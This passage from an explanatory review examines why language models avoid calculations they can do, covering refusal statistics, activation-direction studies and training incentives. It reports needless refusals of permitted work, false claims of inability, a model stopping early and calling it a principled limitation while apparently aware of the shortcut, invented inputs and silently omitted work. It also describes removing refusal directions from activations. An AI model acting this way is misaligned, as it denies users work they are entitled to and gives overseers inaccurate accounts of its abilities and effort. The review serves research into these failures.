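| What triggers it | A request that looks harmful, illegal or against policy | Often unclear, though difficulty, length and answer format may matter |
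| Usual stated reason | The harm an answer could do, or no reason | Inability, missing information or too much output |
| What should change the reply | Removing the harmful part of the request | Splitting the task, changing the format or telling the model to answer anyway |
| Does the developer want it? | Yes, if the request really is harmful | No |

Developers deliberately train models to withhold instructions for making a weapon. They have no reason to want a model to withhold a savings balance, so avoidance is at most a side effect of training for something else. (A developer's instructions can be an exception, as with the tutor that must not give away answers.)

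Safety training can also make a model refuse a harmless calculation. Suppose a chemistry student asks how many grams of chlorine are in a kilogram of table salt, and the model declines because chlorine gas is poisonous. The student gets no answer, just as if the model had claimed to be bad at arithmetic. But the cause is a mistaken judgment about harm, so splitting the calculation into steps probably wouldn't help. So it makes sense to count these refusals separately from other avoidance.

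### Stated reasons and the effect of instructions

Models that decline harmful requests almost never claim to be incapable of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which declined about 77% of the time. A judge model then sorted the refusals by the reason given:

- 70% cited ethics, such as the harm or illegality of the request.
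- 23% gave no reason.
- 6% cited the model's own rules.
- 1% claimed inability.

An explicit claim of inability in reply to a harmless sum is therefore unlikely to be an ordinary safety refusal. A reply that gives no reason is harder to classify. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals. If a model says only "I can't help with that", a tester has to judge from the request whether the reply is a safety refusal.

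Instructions about harm and instructions about evidence can also have different effects. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three small image-reading models questions that could not be answered from the image, for example because they rested on a false premise. They tested three extra instructions: to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence, to refuse any question that "should not be answered", and to refuse harmful requests.

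The first two instructions raised the refusal rate by 18 to 45 percentage points. The instruction about harm changed it by −2 to +13 points. InternVL3-8B, for instance, declined 26.6% of the questions with no extra instruction, 65.5% with the evidence instruction before the question, and 32.9% with the harm instruction in the same place.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the instruction about harm also told the models to answer safe requests normally. Declining was the right response to these questions, so the study measures justified abstention rather than avoidance.

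### Doses and medical disclaimers

A reply to a medical calculation can combine avoidance with a safety refusal. The model may decline because a wrong dose could hurt someone, because it can't work out the dose, or because the question doesn't specify which method to use. It could say "please consult a professional" for any of these reasons.

Suppan, Fubini and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, asked chatbots for the maximum safe dose of a local anesthetic in ten invented cases. They ran the test once, in June 2024, so the results say little about current models:

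| Chatbot | Cases with a figure (of 10) | Figures above the safe limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 2 |
| Copilot | 9 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 9 |

ChatGPT's unsafe figures averaged about three times the safe dose (198% over the limit). Gemini gave ranges for three cases and no answer for the other seven, and it recommended consulting a medical professional. Two of the three ranges were too high even at the lower end, so Gemini would probably have gotten many of the other seven cases wrong. Its seven missing answers are therefore poor examples of avoidance. *User Beware*, a case series on dosing for patients with kidney impairment, reports that identical questions can produce meaningfully different answers.

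The dose questions may also have had more than one defensible answer. Suppan and colleagues' main method uses body-mass index and ideal weight to choose a weight of at most 70 kg for the calculation. It then multiplies that weight by the drug's limit per kilogram and subtracts 20% for one risk factor, such as being 70 or older, or 30% for two or more. A simpler and more common method uses only the patient's weight.

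Take an invented drug with a limit of 3 mg per kilogram, and a 75-year-old who weighs 80 kg and has an ideal weight of 66 kg:

- Full method: 66 × 3 × 0.8 = 158.4 mg
- Actual weight only: 80 × 3 = 240 mg

Only four of ChatGPT's ten answers were too high when judged by the actual-weight method. A chatbot would therefore be sensible to ask which method to use, unless the prompt specifies one.

If the prompt does specify the method, the model only has to multiply three numbers. Current models that can solve the beam and disk problems should be able to do that, so a claim of inability would be implausible. The developer might still want the model to withhold doses from the public, in which case the reply is a policy refusal. A tester could check whether the medical setting triggered the reply by asking for the same calculation in a question about fertilizer.

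Body-mass index on its own is a clearer case. For someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall, it is 70/1.75² = 22.9. The formula is standard, and many public charts show the answer. Giving a medical disclaimer instead of the figure is avoidance, but giving both counts as attempting the task. Nobody seems to have published how often models give only the disclaimer.

### "Learned incapacity"

A model may also say it can't do a task when the real reason is a policy. For example, given two price lists, a model might add up a rival company's charges but say it is unable to add up its own developer's. The arithmetic is the same, so the claim must be false.

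*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a similar pattern on tasks that don't involve calculation. The term "learned incapacity" comes from learned helplessness, in which people stop trying, even when they could succeed, after repeated bad experiences they couldn't control. Lee suggests that training on human ratings (RLHF) can have a comparable effect. If answers on a sensitive topic earn low ratings, a model may learn to say that it can't answer even though it can.

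The evidence is an 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and one unnamed commercial model in December 2025. The model analyzed the market for AI hiring startups in Korea, including regulations, competitors and possible business models. When Lee asked for critical judgments about the model's own provider, the model replied that it had no access to internal documents. It had judged other companies without such access, and it agreed this was "an obvious inconsistency" when Lee pointed it out.

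That admission is weak evidence, because Lee deliberately pressed the model about its contradictions and chatbots often agree with a persistent user. The tasks were also quite different, since public information is enough to assess a market, but finding out whether a company trained its model to promote a paid product may require internal documents.

Some of Lee's labels are doubtful too. In two of the turns labeled as refusals, the model conceded that its recommendations sounded like a sales pitch. In another, it told Lee, probably correctly, that describing its behavior was not the same as finding a way to manipulate its internals.

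Lee considers three other explanations: a filter that reacts to certain words, a real lack of information, and caution about legal liability. Lee argues that none of them explains everything in the conversation, but accepts that liability could be part of the cause and that one conversation cannot show how common the pattern is or what produces it. A stronger test would be to ask several models the same question about many companies, changing only the company name and starting a new conversation each time.

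### Comparing refusals inside the model

Another approach is to examine a model's *activations* before it replies. These are the numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. If two kinds of refusal change the activations in similar ways, they may share a mechanism.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions that the model could not answer. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number, but for different people or organizations:

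| | Model should decline | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named person in the user's building | The building's management office |

The researchers tested three small downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a version of each that they had trained further in both kinds of refusal. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models declined the two in the left column and answered the two in the right.

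For each set, they recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. They subtracted the activations for the answered knowledge prompt from those for the declined one, then averaged the differences over all 213 sets. The result is a *direction*, a list of numbers that describes how the activations typically shift when the model is about to decline. They did the same for the safety prompts.

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions line up, whatever their length:

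cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lengths of the two directions. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of about 0.71.

The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, or an angle of 37 to 46 degrees, at the layer where they were most similar. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the overlap is large.

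However, some of the similarity between the two directions may have nothing to do with refusing. In the phone-number example, both answerable prompts replace a person with an organization, and the instructions for writing both kinds of answerable prompts recommended public institutions. A shared shift from "organization" to "person" would make the two directions look more alike.

### Committing to a refusal and settling the grounds

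Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations whether the model would decline a prompt. A classifier trained only on safety prompts was right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge prompts, almost the same as on new safety prompts (82% to 86%). A classifier trained only on knowledge prompts was right 95% to 96% of the time on new knowledge prompts, but only 58% to 63% on safety prompts, where guessing would score 50%.

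The researchers conclude that safety refusals depend mostly on a signal shared by both kinds of refusal, while knowledge refusals also have a strong signal of their own. The knowledge classifier may instead have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which would work well for invented people and documents but fail on requests about real ones.

In the last few layers, knowledge refusals and safety refusals separated more sharply. The direction they shared favored words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between their directions favored words such as "presently" on the knowledge side, and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side.

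Son and colleagues call this process "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing and then chooses a reason. The order is probably less strict than that, since the gap between the two classifiers already appeared in the early layers. If models decline calculations in the same way, that could help explain why the reason they state is sometimes wrong. For example, the assistant in the programming conversations called a probability problem too complex and then solved it.

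### Using the directions to change replies

Son and colleagues tested whether each direction causes refusals, which similarity alone does not show. They added each direction to the activations while the three further-trained models processed prompts they would normally answer. Refusals rose strongly in the Llama model, moderately in the Qwen model and only slightly in the Gemma model. In an example in the paper, adding the part specific to knowledge refusals produced a reply about uncertainty, and adding the part specific to safety refusals produced one about safety.

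Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran similar tests with 11 kinds of refusal in three small models. Some of these kinds are closer to avoidance, including refusals of requests that lack information or exceed the model's abilities. The directions were less alike than in Son and colleagues' study, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

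Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models decline nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. The direction for requests beyond the model's abilities produced replies about impossibility, and the safety directions produced replies about harm or illegality.

The direction for incomplete requests, the category closest to a clarification question, had the least consistent effect. Each model had originally declined half of its test prompts and answered the other half, so the starting refusal rate was 50%. Adding this direction raised the rate to over 90% in the Gemma model but left it at about 50% in the Qwen model.

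Joad and colleagues also removed the safety direction from the activations. Most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests of other kinds. This suggests inability claims and requests for missing information depend partly on something other than the safety direction. But in a separate test on a mixed pool of declined prompts, removing the same direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of request turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers.

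Son and colleagues' knowledge prompts were about fictional or unverifiable things, so the models were right to decline them. No one has tested whether a model uses the same shared mechanism when it declines a calculation it could do, such as the savings question.

### Needless refusals depend on the task

A mechanism found with one kind of request may also work differently with another. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied harmless tasks that involve alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. These refusals are misfires of safety training, and in Llama-3.1-8B their frequency varied greatly with the task:

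| Task | Harmless prompts | Needlessly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 36.7% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 47 | 27.7% |
| Picking out keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Labeling parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling the words | 186 | 0.5% |

The prompt sets differed in size, so the texts were not identical across tasks, but a gap between 37% and 0.5% is hard to attribute to the texts alone.

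The activations depended on the task in a similar way. Maskey and colleagues calculated a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the set of directions a single direction could represent. In Llama, one direction captured 80% of the set for justified refusals of harmful requests but only 47% for needless refusals. The difference was much smaller in the other two models they tested, with 79% and 75% in Qwen and 74% and 67% in Gemma.

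In Llama, removing one general refusal direction cut needless refusals from 55% to 25%, but also cut justified refusals from 65% to 20%. A method tailored to each task eliminated the needless refusals and left justified ones at 30%.

This doesn't contradict the large overlap that Son and colleagues found, because they used prompts that a model should decline. But it means that a direction calculated from phone-number requests or translations might not apply to sums. None of Maskey and colleagues' 12 tasks involved arithmetic. The closest are perhaps labeling parts of speech and shuffling words, since both apply a mechanical procedure to the text, and the model rarely declined to do either.

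## What in a model's training could produce avoidance?

No published experiment shows why a model declines a calculation that it could do. Researchers, developers and commentators have suggested at least five causes:

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples in which older models decline | Refusals on tasks that older models did badly | Such examples exist, but their effect on arithmetic is untested |
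| Ratings and pressure to save computation | Refusals and gaps when the output is long | Expert opinion and one company's explanation |
| Imitation of people | Refusals on tasks that people find tedious | Conjecture |
| A low estimate of the model's own ability | Refusals on tasks where the model underrates itself | Indirect, and mostly points the other way |
| Scoring that punishes wrong answers | More refusals as the penalty rises | A training experiment on competition mathematics |

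Training that rewards only correct final answers seems to have the opposite effect, because it makes models answer questions they should decline.

### Examples from older models

In the first stage of post-training, a model learns from prompts paired with suitable replies. For each pair, the training tries to minimize:

loss = −log P(reply | prompt)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the reply. The formula does not measure whether the reply is true of the model being trained. If a third of the example replies to large multiplications claim inability, the loss is lowest when the model also claims inability about a third of the time, even if it could get every product right. A statement that was true of a 2023 chatbot can therefore become false when a more capable model learns to repeat it.

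Public training sets contain many refusals by older models. The table shows where von Recum and colleagues found most of the 8,650 refusals they labeled:

| Collection | Source of the replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Various chatbots | 4,894 |
| OpenOrca | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1,315 |
| Natural Instructions | Existing language datasets | 1,182 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 884 |
| Alpaca | A GPT-3 model | 120 |
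| Dolly | People | 27 |

About 86% of the refusals in the table came from collections of model replies. These refusals include both categories relevant to calculation, Skills and Missing Context, but any count of either would be rough because annotators often disagreed. In the sample that four people labeled, when Skills was the most common label for a refusal, it made up only 52% of the labels on average, compared with 64% when Missing Context was the most common.

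Even exact counts would not show how often a model encounters such claims in training, because the researchers searched for text similar to known refusals rather than sampling the training data at random. Some public datasets also leave out refusals because their makers want models that decline less.

If models inherited their refusals from these examples, they should mostly decline tasks that older models did badly, such as multiplying six-digit numbers. The evidence does not fit this prediction well. Refusals were common in the selected calculator-style chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet chatbots in October 2025 almost never declined everyday calculations. GPT-6-Luna declined beam problems, which probably appear rarely in old chat logs. Later stages of training may overwrite most of what a model learns from examples of refusals.

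In the closest experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a small model to ask about missing information, and it asked needless questions more often. Researchers could test false claims of inability in a similar way by training two copies of a model on the same examples, except that one copy's set would leave out refusals to do arithmetic. They could then compare how often each copy declines calculations it can do.

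### Ratings and the cost of long replies

In Nolan's July 2026 article, Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, argues that pushing models too hard to be concise makes them do less than the user asked. He says models first learned to write long answers because human graders preferred them, as they looked more thorough. Developers then pushed models to be concise because long answers cost more.

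In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, similarly argues that developers train models to solve problems with little computation because it saves money. He says this goal can conflict with the user's instructions.

An invented example shows how this could work. A user asks for a repayment table of 360 rows, and each row takes 20 tokens. Raters would give the full table 1 point and a 12-row sample 0.8 points. The developer then subtracts a charge for length:

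| Charge per 1,000 tokens | Score of full table | Score of 12-row sample | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | Full table |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.80 | Full table |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.79 | Sample |

The raters always prefer the full table, and the model can always write it, but the highest charge makes the sample the better-rewarded reply.

This explanation predicts avoidance when the output is long. It fits GPT-4o's reluctance to list a thousand French numbers, but not a refusal to state a bank balance, since "I cannot do precise calculations" is longer than "$53,892.27". A reasoning model might still save computation by skipping the intermediate steps, which could matter for hard tasks such as GPT-6-Luna's beam problems.

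Neither Singhal nor Bengio cites an experiment. The closest thing to evidence is Anthropic's explanation for the "lazy" behavior of Claude Code, but Anthropic blamed the push for concision as only one of several faults, so we can't tell how much it mattered. In the code-repair experiment, promising partial credit led to many more repair attempts, which suggests the prospect of reward affects effort. However, the promise was in the prompt, so the result shows little about training.

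Goedecke suggests that raters may have marked down long, repetitive output because they wanted the assistant to seem like a friendly person. This seems to contradict Singhal's claim that raters like length, but both could be right if raters like long explanations and dislike long lists.

### Imitation of people

Goedecke's preferred explanation is that models imitate people. Someone asked to count to a thousand would probably refuse, or count to thirty and say "come on, you know the rest". A model learns from human writing, and post-training teaches it to play a humanlike assistant, so it may react to tedious work the same way.

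Goedecke also mentions a simpler possibility, that training data contains few long, repetitive lists. If that is the cause, adding some should fix the problem. If the cause is imitation instead, it might help to describe the model in the prompt as a program that prints tables. Nobody seems to have compared the two explanations.

Some excuses sound human. The Redwood account describes models that blamed unfinished work on time limits that did not exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's pre-release tests, mentions that the model kept telling users to go to bed. People commonly say such things to each other, and it is hard to see what reward a model would earn by saying them.

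On the other hand, models routinely do calculations that most people would refuse to try without a calculator. Chatbots almost always answer questions like the one about 78 weeks of compound interest, and GPT-5 could do more than 2,100 additions in a single reply. In the puzzle-skipping experiment, a base version of Llama skipped nothing, which hints that training on human text alone does not make a model decline tasks. Goedecke's idea is therefore a conjecture, and it explains the tone of some refusals better than how often they happen.

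### Underestimating its own ability

A model might also decline a calculation because it underestimates its chance of getting it right. Most research has found that models overestimate their chances, as in the programming and terminal tasks described earlier. But those results are averages, and a model that is overconfident on most tasks could still underestimate its chances on a few and avoid only those.

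Old text in the training data may lead a model to underestimate its abilities. Much writing about language models from 2023 says that they are bad at arithmetic, and a newer model may learn this as a fact about itself. Honesty training could have a similar effect. Anthropic says it trains Claude to decline when it is not confident and to avoid claiming abilities that it lacks. A model could apply this lesson too broadly and deny abilities that it has.

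Some of Anthropic's tests would not detect false claims of inability. In one, the model gets 500 requests for tasks such as running code or reading a file, but has no tool for the job. Opus 4.8 did best of the Claude models. In another, the model must give the exact command for a program it has never seen, with no way to look it up. Opus 4.8 was nearly perfect, making less than a tenth as many errors as Opus 4.7. Admitting inability is always right in both tests, so a model that claimed inability every time would get a perfect score.

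To test whether models avoid tasks because they underestimate their own ability, researchers could ask a model to estimate its chance of solving each problem, let it decide whether to answer, and then require it to attempt the problems it declined. If underestimation is the cause, the model should solve far more of the declined problems than it predicted. Nobody seems to have published this test for calculations.

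### Scoring that punishes wrong answers

Suppose that training gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and takes away λ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − λ(1 − p)

Answering beats declining only when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The table shows the best policy for a model with an 85% chance of getting a sum right:

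| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance needed to answer | Best policy at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | Answer |
| 1 | Above 50% | Answer |
| 3 | Above 75% | Answer |
| 9 | Above 90% | Decline |

Declining in the last row would count as task avoidance, since 85% is surely a fair chance. But the model would decline because it has learned what earns the most points, not because it has misjudged its ability.

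Penalties for wrong answers can also make a low self-estimate more harmful. A model that has a 95% chance of being right but estimates it at 85% would still answer under a penalty of three points but would decline under a penalty of nine. With no penalty, it should answer even if it thinks its chance is only 1%.

Of the possible causes, penalties for wrong answers have the best experimental support. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained with a ten-point penalty declined many competition problems that a version trained without one could solve. When Yang and Wang put a similar rule in their prompts, some models declined more of the solvable engineering problems, although most still declined none.

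It is unclear whether commercial developers use such penalties for calculations, but Opus 4.8 showed a similar trade-off on factual questions. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers of six Claude models on four tests of factual recall, mainly because it abstained when unsure. Its score for right answers minus wrong ones was about the same as Opus 4.7's.

If wrong answers fell and that score barely moved, right answers must have fallen by about as much. Assuming the two models had about the same knowledge, Opus 4.8 lost roughly one right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. That may be worthwhile for obscure facts, but on a calculation the model can often check its work instead of declining to answer.

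### Rewarding correct answers has the opposite effect

Developers train many reasoning models on problems with known answers, using a program that rewards correct final answers. If wrong answers, refusals and clarification questions all earn nothing, the model can earn a reward only by answering correctly. When every training problem is solvable, this should remove needless refusals and questions. But it may also remove justified ones, because the training includes no problems where declining or asking is the better choice.

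Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. They measured how often each copy abstained on questions it should not answer. Training on examples and then on preferences between replies mostly increased abstention. The last stage, which rewarded checkable answers in mathematics and instruction-following, reduced it.

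Questions that lacked necessary context, the kind closest to an underspecified calculation, were an exception. For these, abstention had already dropped sharply during training on examples. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few incomplete questions. If so, the choice of examples also affects how readily a model asks for missing information.

They then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers had started from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed information, and often invented what was missing. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention did not change on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and got worse on another.

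This comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than the Tülu results. Both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, so they may have copied a habit of always reaching an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also only hypothesize that the reward biases models toward confident answers.

Another test comes from Song, Shi and Zhao, who in 2025 published a set of unanswerable mathematics problems based on competition questions. They made the problems unanswerable in five ways, such as deleting a key fact, adding an unrealistic condition or removing the question itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave problems from this set to five open reasoning models. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable:

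| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% |

When the models failed to abstain, they either invented an answer or kept reasoning until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens. One model based its answer on a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem.

The models often had the information they needed to abstain. Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise have run out of tokens, it correctly said "I don't know" at one of these points. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier could also tell from most models' activations whether a problem was answerable, with over 80% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models recognized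 many of the flaws but lacked the confidence to act on them.

If rewards for correct answers work this way, they should lead to less open avoidance and more invented answers. Huang and colleagues' results on mathematics problems fit this, since reasoning models often failed to ask needed questions and rarely asked needless ones. The statistics exams fit too, since GPT-5.4 reached a conclusion more often than GPT-5 but gave more wrong answers. GPT-6-Luna is an obvious exception because it made many needless refusals.

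In its review of the training of Opus 4.8, a larger and more recent model, Anthropic also found cases in which the model made up missing inputs instead of pointing out the gap, as earlier Claude models had done.

Such rewards might even encourage a model to leave out work without saying so. If a program checks only the final balance in a 360-row repayment table, a reply that omits half the rows gets the same reward as a complete one.

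### Hesitation and early stopping in Claude Opus 4.8

Recent models still show avoidance, however. Anthropic collected comments from people who tried Opus 4.8 before its release in May 2026, and a recurring complaint was "excessive hesitation and early stopping", often because the model paused during agent tasks to ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic gives no rates. It says that none of the feedback was entirely new compared with past models, and that some of it did not match Anthropic's own measurements.

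The same users also complained that the model was overconfident about facts, so a general lack or excess of confidence can't explain all of the feedback. The model may have been too confident when answering questions and too cautious when carrying out tasks.

Anthropic also asked another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of its alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The review describes a pattern of Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting this as "a principled limitation". It adds that evidence from inside the model suggested Opus 4.8 was aware of taking a shortcut. If that is right, a low estimate of its own ability would not explain these cases. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable", but this is a single remark written by a model, and the review does not describe the evidence.

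Anthropic argues that as Claude becomes more capable, many apparent failures of ability are better seen as failures of alignment, meaning that the model does not behave as its developer intended. In its example, an early model that fails to mention an important fact probably did not notice it, whereas a newer one may have noticed it and still left it out. By the same reasoning, inability is a likely explanation when a weak model stops halfway through a repayment table, but a much less likely one when the model can complete long programming tasks.

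Training a model to be concise and penalizing it for wrong answers could each produce avoidance, so calling the behavior an alignment failure does not identify its cause. Opus 4.8 did very well on four tests of diligence that Anthropic ran. When it had to trace a value through deliberately misleading code, it never gave a wrong answer, while Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time. But Anthropic says the tests are short and simple, which makes them less informative about the long tasks where such failures are most likely. The tests also don't measure how often the model asks needless questions.

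## What reduces avoidance without producing more invented answers?

No published remedy has been shown to stop a model from needlessly declining calculations. Most researchers have worked on the opposite fault, invented answers, and some also report how many needless refusals or questions their remedies cause. An instruction to answer complete problems and decline incomplete ones had the smallest side effects. Training changed the models' behavior more, but usually made them decline or question more tasks they could have completed.

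### When is an attempt worthwhile?

The threshold for training penalties also works as a rule for users. If a right answer is worth V to the user, a wrong one costs C and declining is worth nothing, an attempt with a chance p of being right is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average. It beats declining when:

p > C/(V + C)

The table shows the result for p = 0.7 and V = 1:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Chance needed | Average value of an attempt | Better choice |
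|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | Attempt |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 | Decline |

A model can sometimes raise p by checking the sum before it decides. Telling the user that the result is uncertain may lower C, because the user then knows to check it.

Asking a question also takes the user's time, which counts as a loss of q, so a question is worth asking only if it raises the average value by more than q. Asking for a value already in the prompt brings no new information, so p stays at 0.7 and the user loses q. If C is 1 and the user's reply raises p to 0.95, the average value rises from 0.4 to 0.9, so the question is worth asking if q is below 0.5. If the reply raises p only to 0.72, the gain is 0.04, and even a small q could outweigh it.

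### Instructions in the prompt

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested an instruction with two halves. It told the model to answer if the given information was enough and to abstain if it was not. The test set contained 340 solvable and 404 unanswerable problems in mathematics, history and science. The table shows the results for two small reasoning models, along with those of a training method described below:

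| Model | Remedy | Solvable: right | Solvable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Training on one problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 92.1% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction | 90.0% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Training on one problem | 89.1% | 2.6% | 85.9% |

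The instruction made both models decline far more of the unanswerable problems. It added two needless refusals for the smaller model and none for the larger one. Wagner's instruction to look for false assumptions made a small Llama model dispute 57% of sound questions. The second half of Li and Gu's instruction may explain the difference, although the models and questions also differed.

The effect of a one-sided hint is harder to judge. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, gave older models 1,000 faulty science questions. GPT-4 pointed out the fault in 34.9% of them with no hint and in 48.6% when the prompt told it to mention anything that prevented a valid answer. Asked directly whether each question had an issue, it answered yes for 88.1%. But every question was faulty, so a model that objected to everything would have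 scored 100%.

### Attempts with stated assumptions

When a problem leaves out a number, a model can sometimes work out part of the answer instead of declining or inventing the number. In one of Li and Gu's problems, the price of a payphone call drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, and the user wants the cost of a 36-minute call. The problem doesn't give the opening rate, but the last 20 minutes cost $4. The opening rate must be higher than $0.20, so the first 16 minutes cost more than $3.20. The model can tell the user that the whole call cost more than $7.20 and ask for the opening rate.

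One of Ahn and colleagues' examples also suits this kind of reply. The user describes a classifier tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, with 95% accuracy, 90% precision (the share of its positive results that are correct) and 85% recall (the share of positive cases it finds). The user asks for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.85/(0.90 + 0.85) = 0.874

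GPT-4 gave this figure, and Ahn and colleagues count the reply as a failure because the three percentages are inconsistent. With that precision and recall, accuracy would have to be 87.8%. But F1 does not depend on accuracy, so the most helpful reply would give 0.874 and point out that at least one of the user's figures must be wrong.

Tests can discourage such replies. For the word problems, Li and Gu used an automatic grader that had to accept a reply if it explicitly said the information was insufficient and reject it if it gave a number or a formula with variables. The payphone reply above fits both rules, so its score would depend on how the grader interpreted them.

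Nobody seems to have measured whether asking for an attempt with stated assumptions reduces avoidance. The closest evidence is the code-repair experiment, in which promising partial credit led to many more attempts but no complete repairs.

### Training on a single problem

Training can build an instruction into a model so users don't have to include it in their prompts. AbstentionOPSD does this with two copies of the same model. The "student" gets only the problem, while the "teacher" also gets the two-part instruction and stays fixed during training.

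The student writes a reply. At each point in it, the training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token, w:

D = Σ P_student(w) × log(P_student(w)/P_teacher(w))

D is zero when the copies agree. Suppose the student gives an 80% chance to a token that begins a made-up rate and 20% to one that begins "the rate is missing", while the teacher gives the same tokens 30% and 70%. Then D is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53, using natural logarithms. Training adjusts the student to reduce D. It needs no correct answers and no labels showing which problems are solvable.

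Li and Gu trained each model only on the payphone problem, using 320 of the model's own replies. Qwen3-4B then correctly declined 158 more of the 404 unanswerable problems, but also declined 11 of the 340 solvable ones, up from none. Qwen3-8B correctly declined 154 more unanswerable problems and declined 9 solvable ones.

Training mainly changed what Qwen3-4B did after it noticed a problem with a question. In its written reasoning before training, the model identified a problem with 316 of the unanswerable questions, but it still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of them (43%). After training, it identified a problem with 356 and gave an unsupported answer to 16 of them (4.5%).

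As a control, Li and Gu also trained Qwen3-4B on solvable problems. Before training, the model declined 47.0% of the unanswerable problems. Training on the payphone problem with the opening rate restored did not help, as the model then declined 45.8%. But training on an ordinary sum about picking apples raised the figure to 60.9%, with only one needless refusal. Li and Gu count this control as a failure, although it produced more than a third of the benefit of the payphone problem without the rate. Missing information in the training example therefore seems to explain much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

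The side effects also depended on the example. With two other incomplete problems, which Li and Gu picked from the middle of a ranking, the model declined 6.5% and 6.8% of the solvable problems. They also found that longer training gradually made models decline more of the hard science questions they should have answered.

Neither of the two larger models declined any solvable problems before training, so the experiment could not have shown a reduction in avoidance. The same training might increase avoidance in a model such as GPT-6-Luna, which already declines many solvable problems. One could instead instruct the teacher to finish every solvable calculation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

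### Training a model to ask useful questions

CIGAsk is a training method that rewards a model for asking questions when the answers would help. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng used it mainly on questions about company accounts. Roughly 16% of these questions were ambiguous. For example, one didn't specify the year for an "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table listed figures for both 2018 and 2019.

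During training, another model played the user and knew what the user had meant. The model received three rewards:

- **Answer:** a score for how closely the final answer matched the correct one.
- **Information:** a reward for each question, based on how much the user's reply helped.
- **Timing:** 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and a loss of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

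To calculate the information reward, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer, with reply) − log P(correct answer, without reply)

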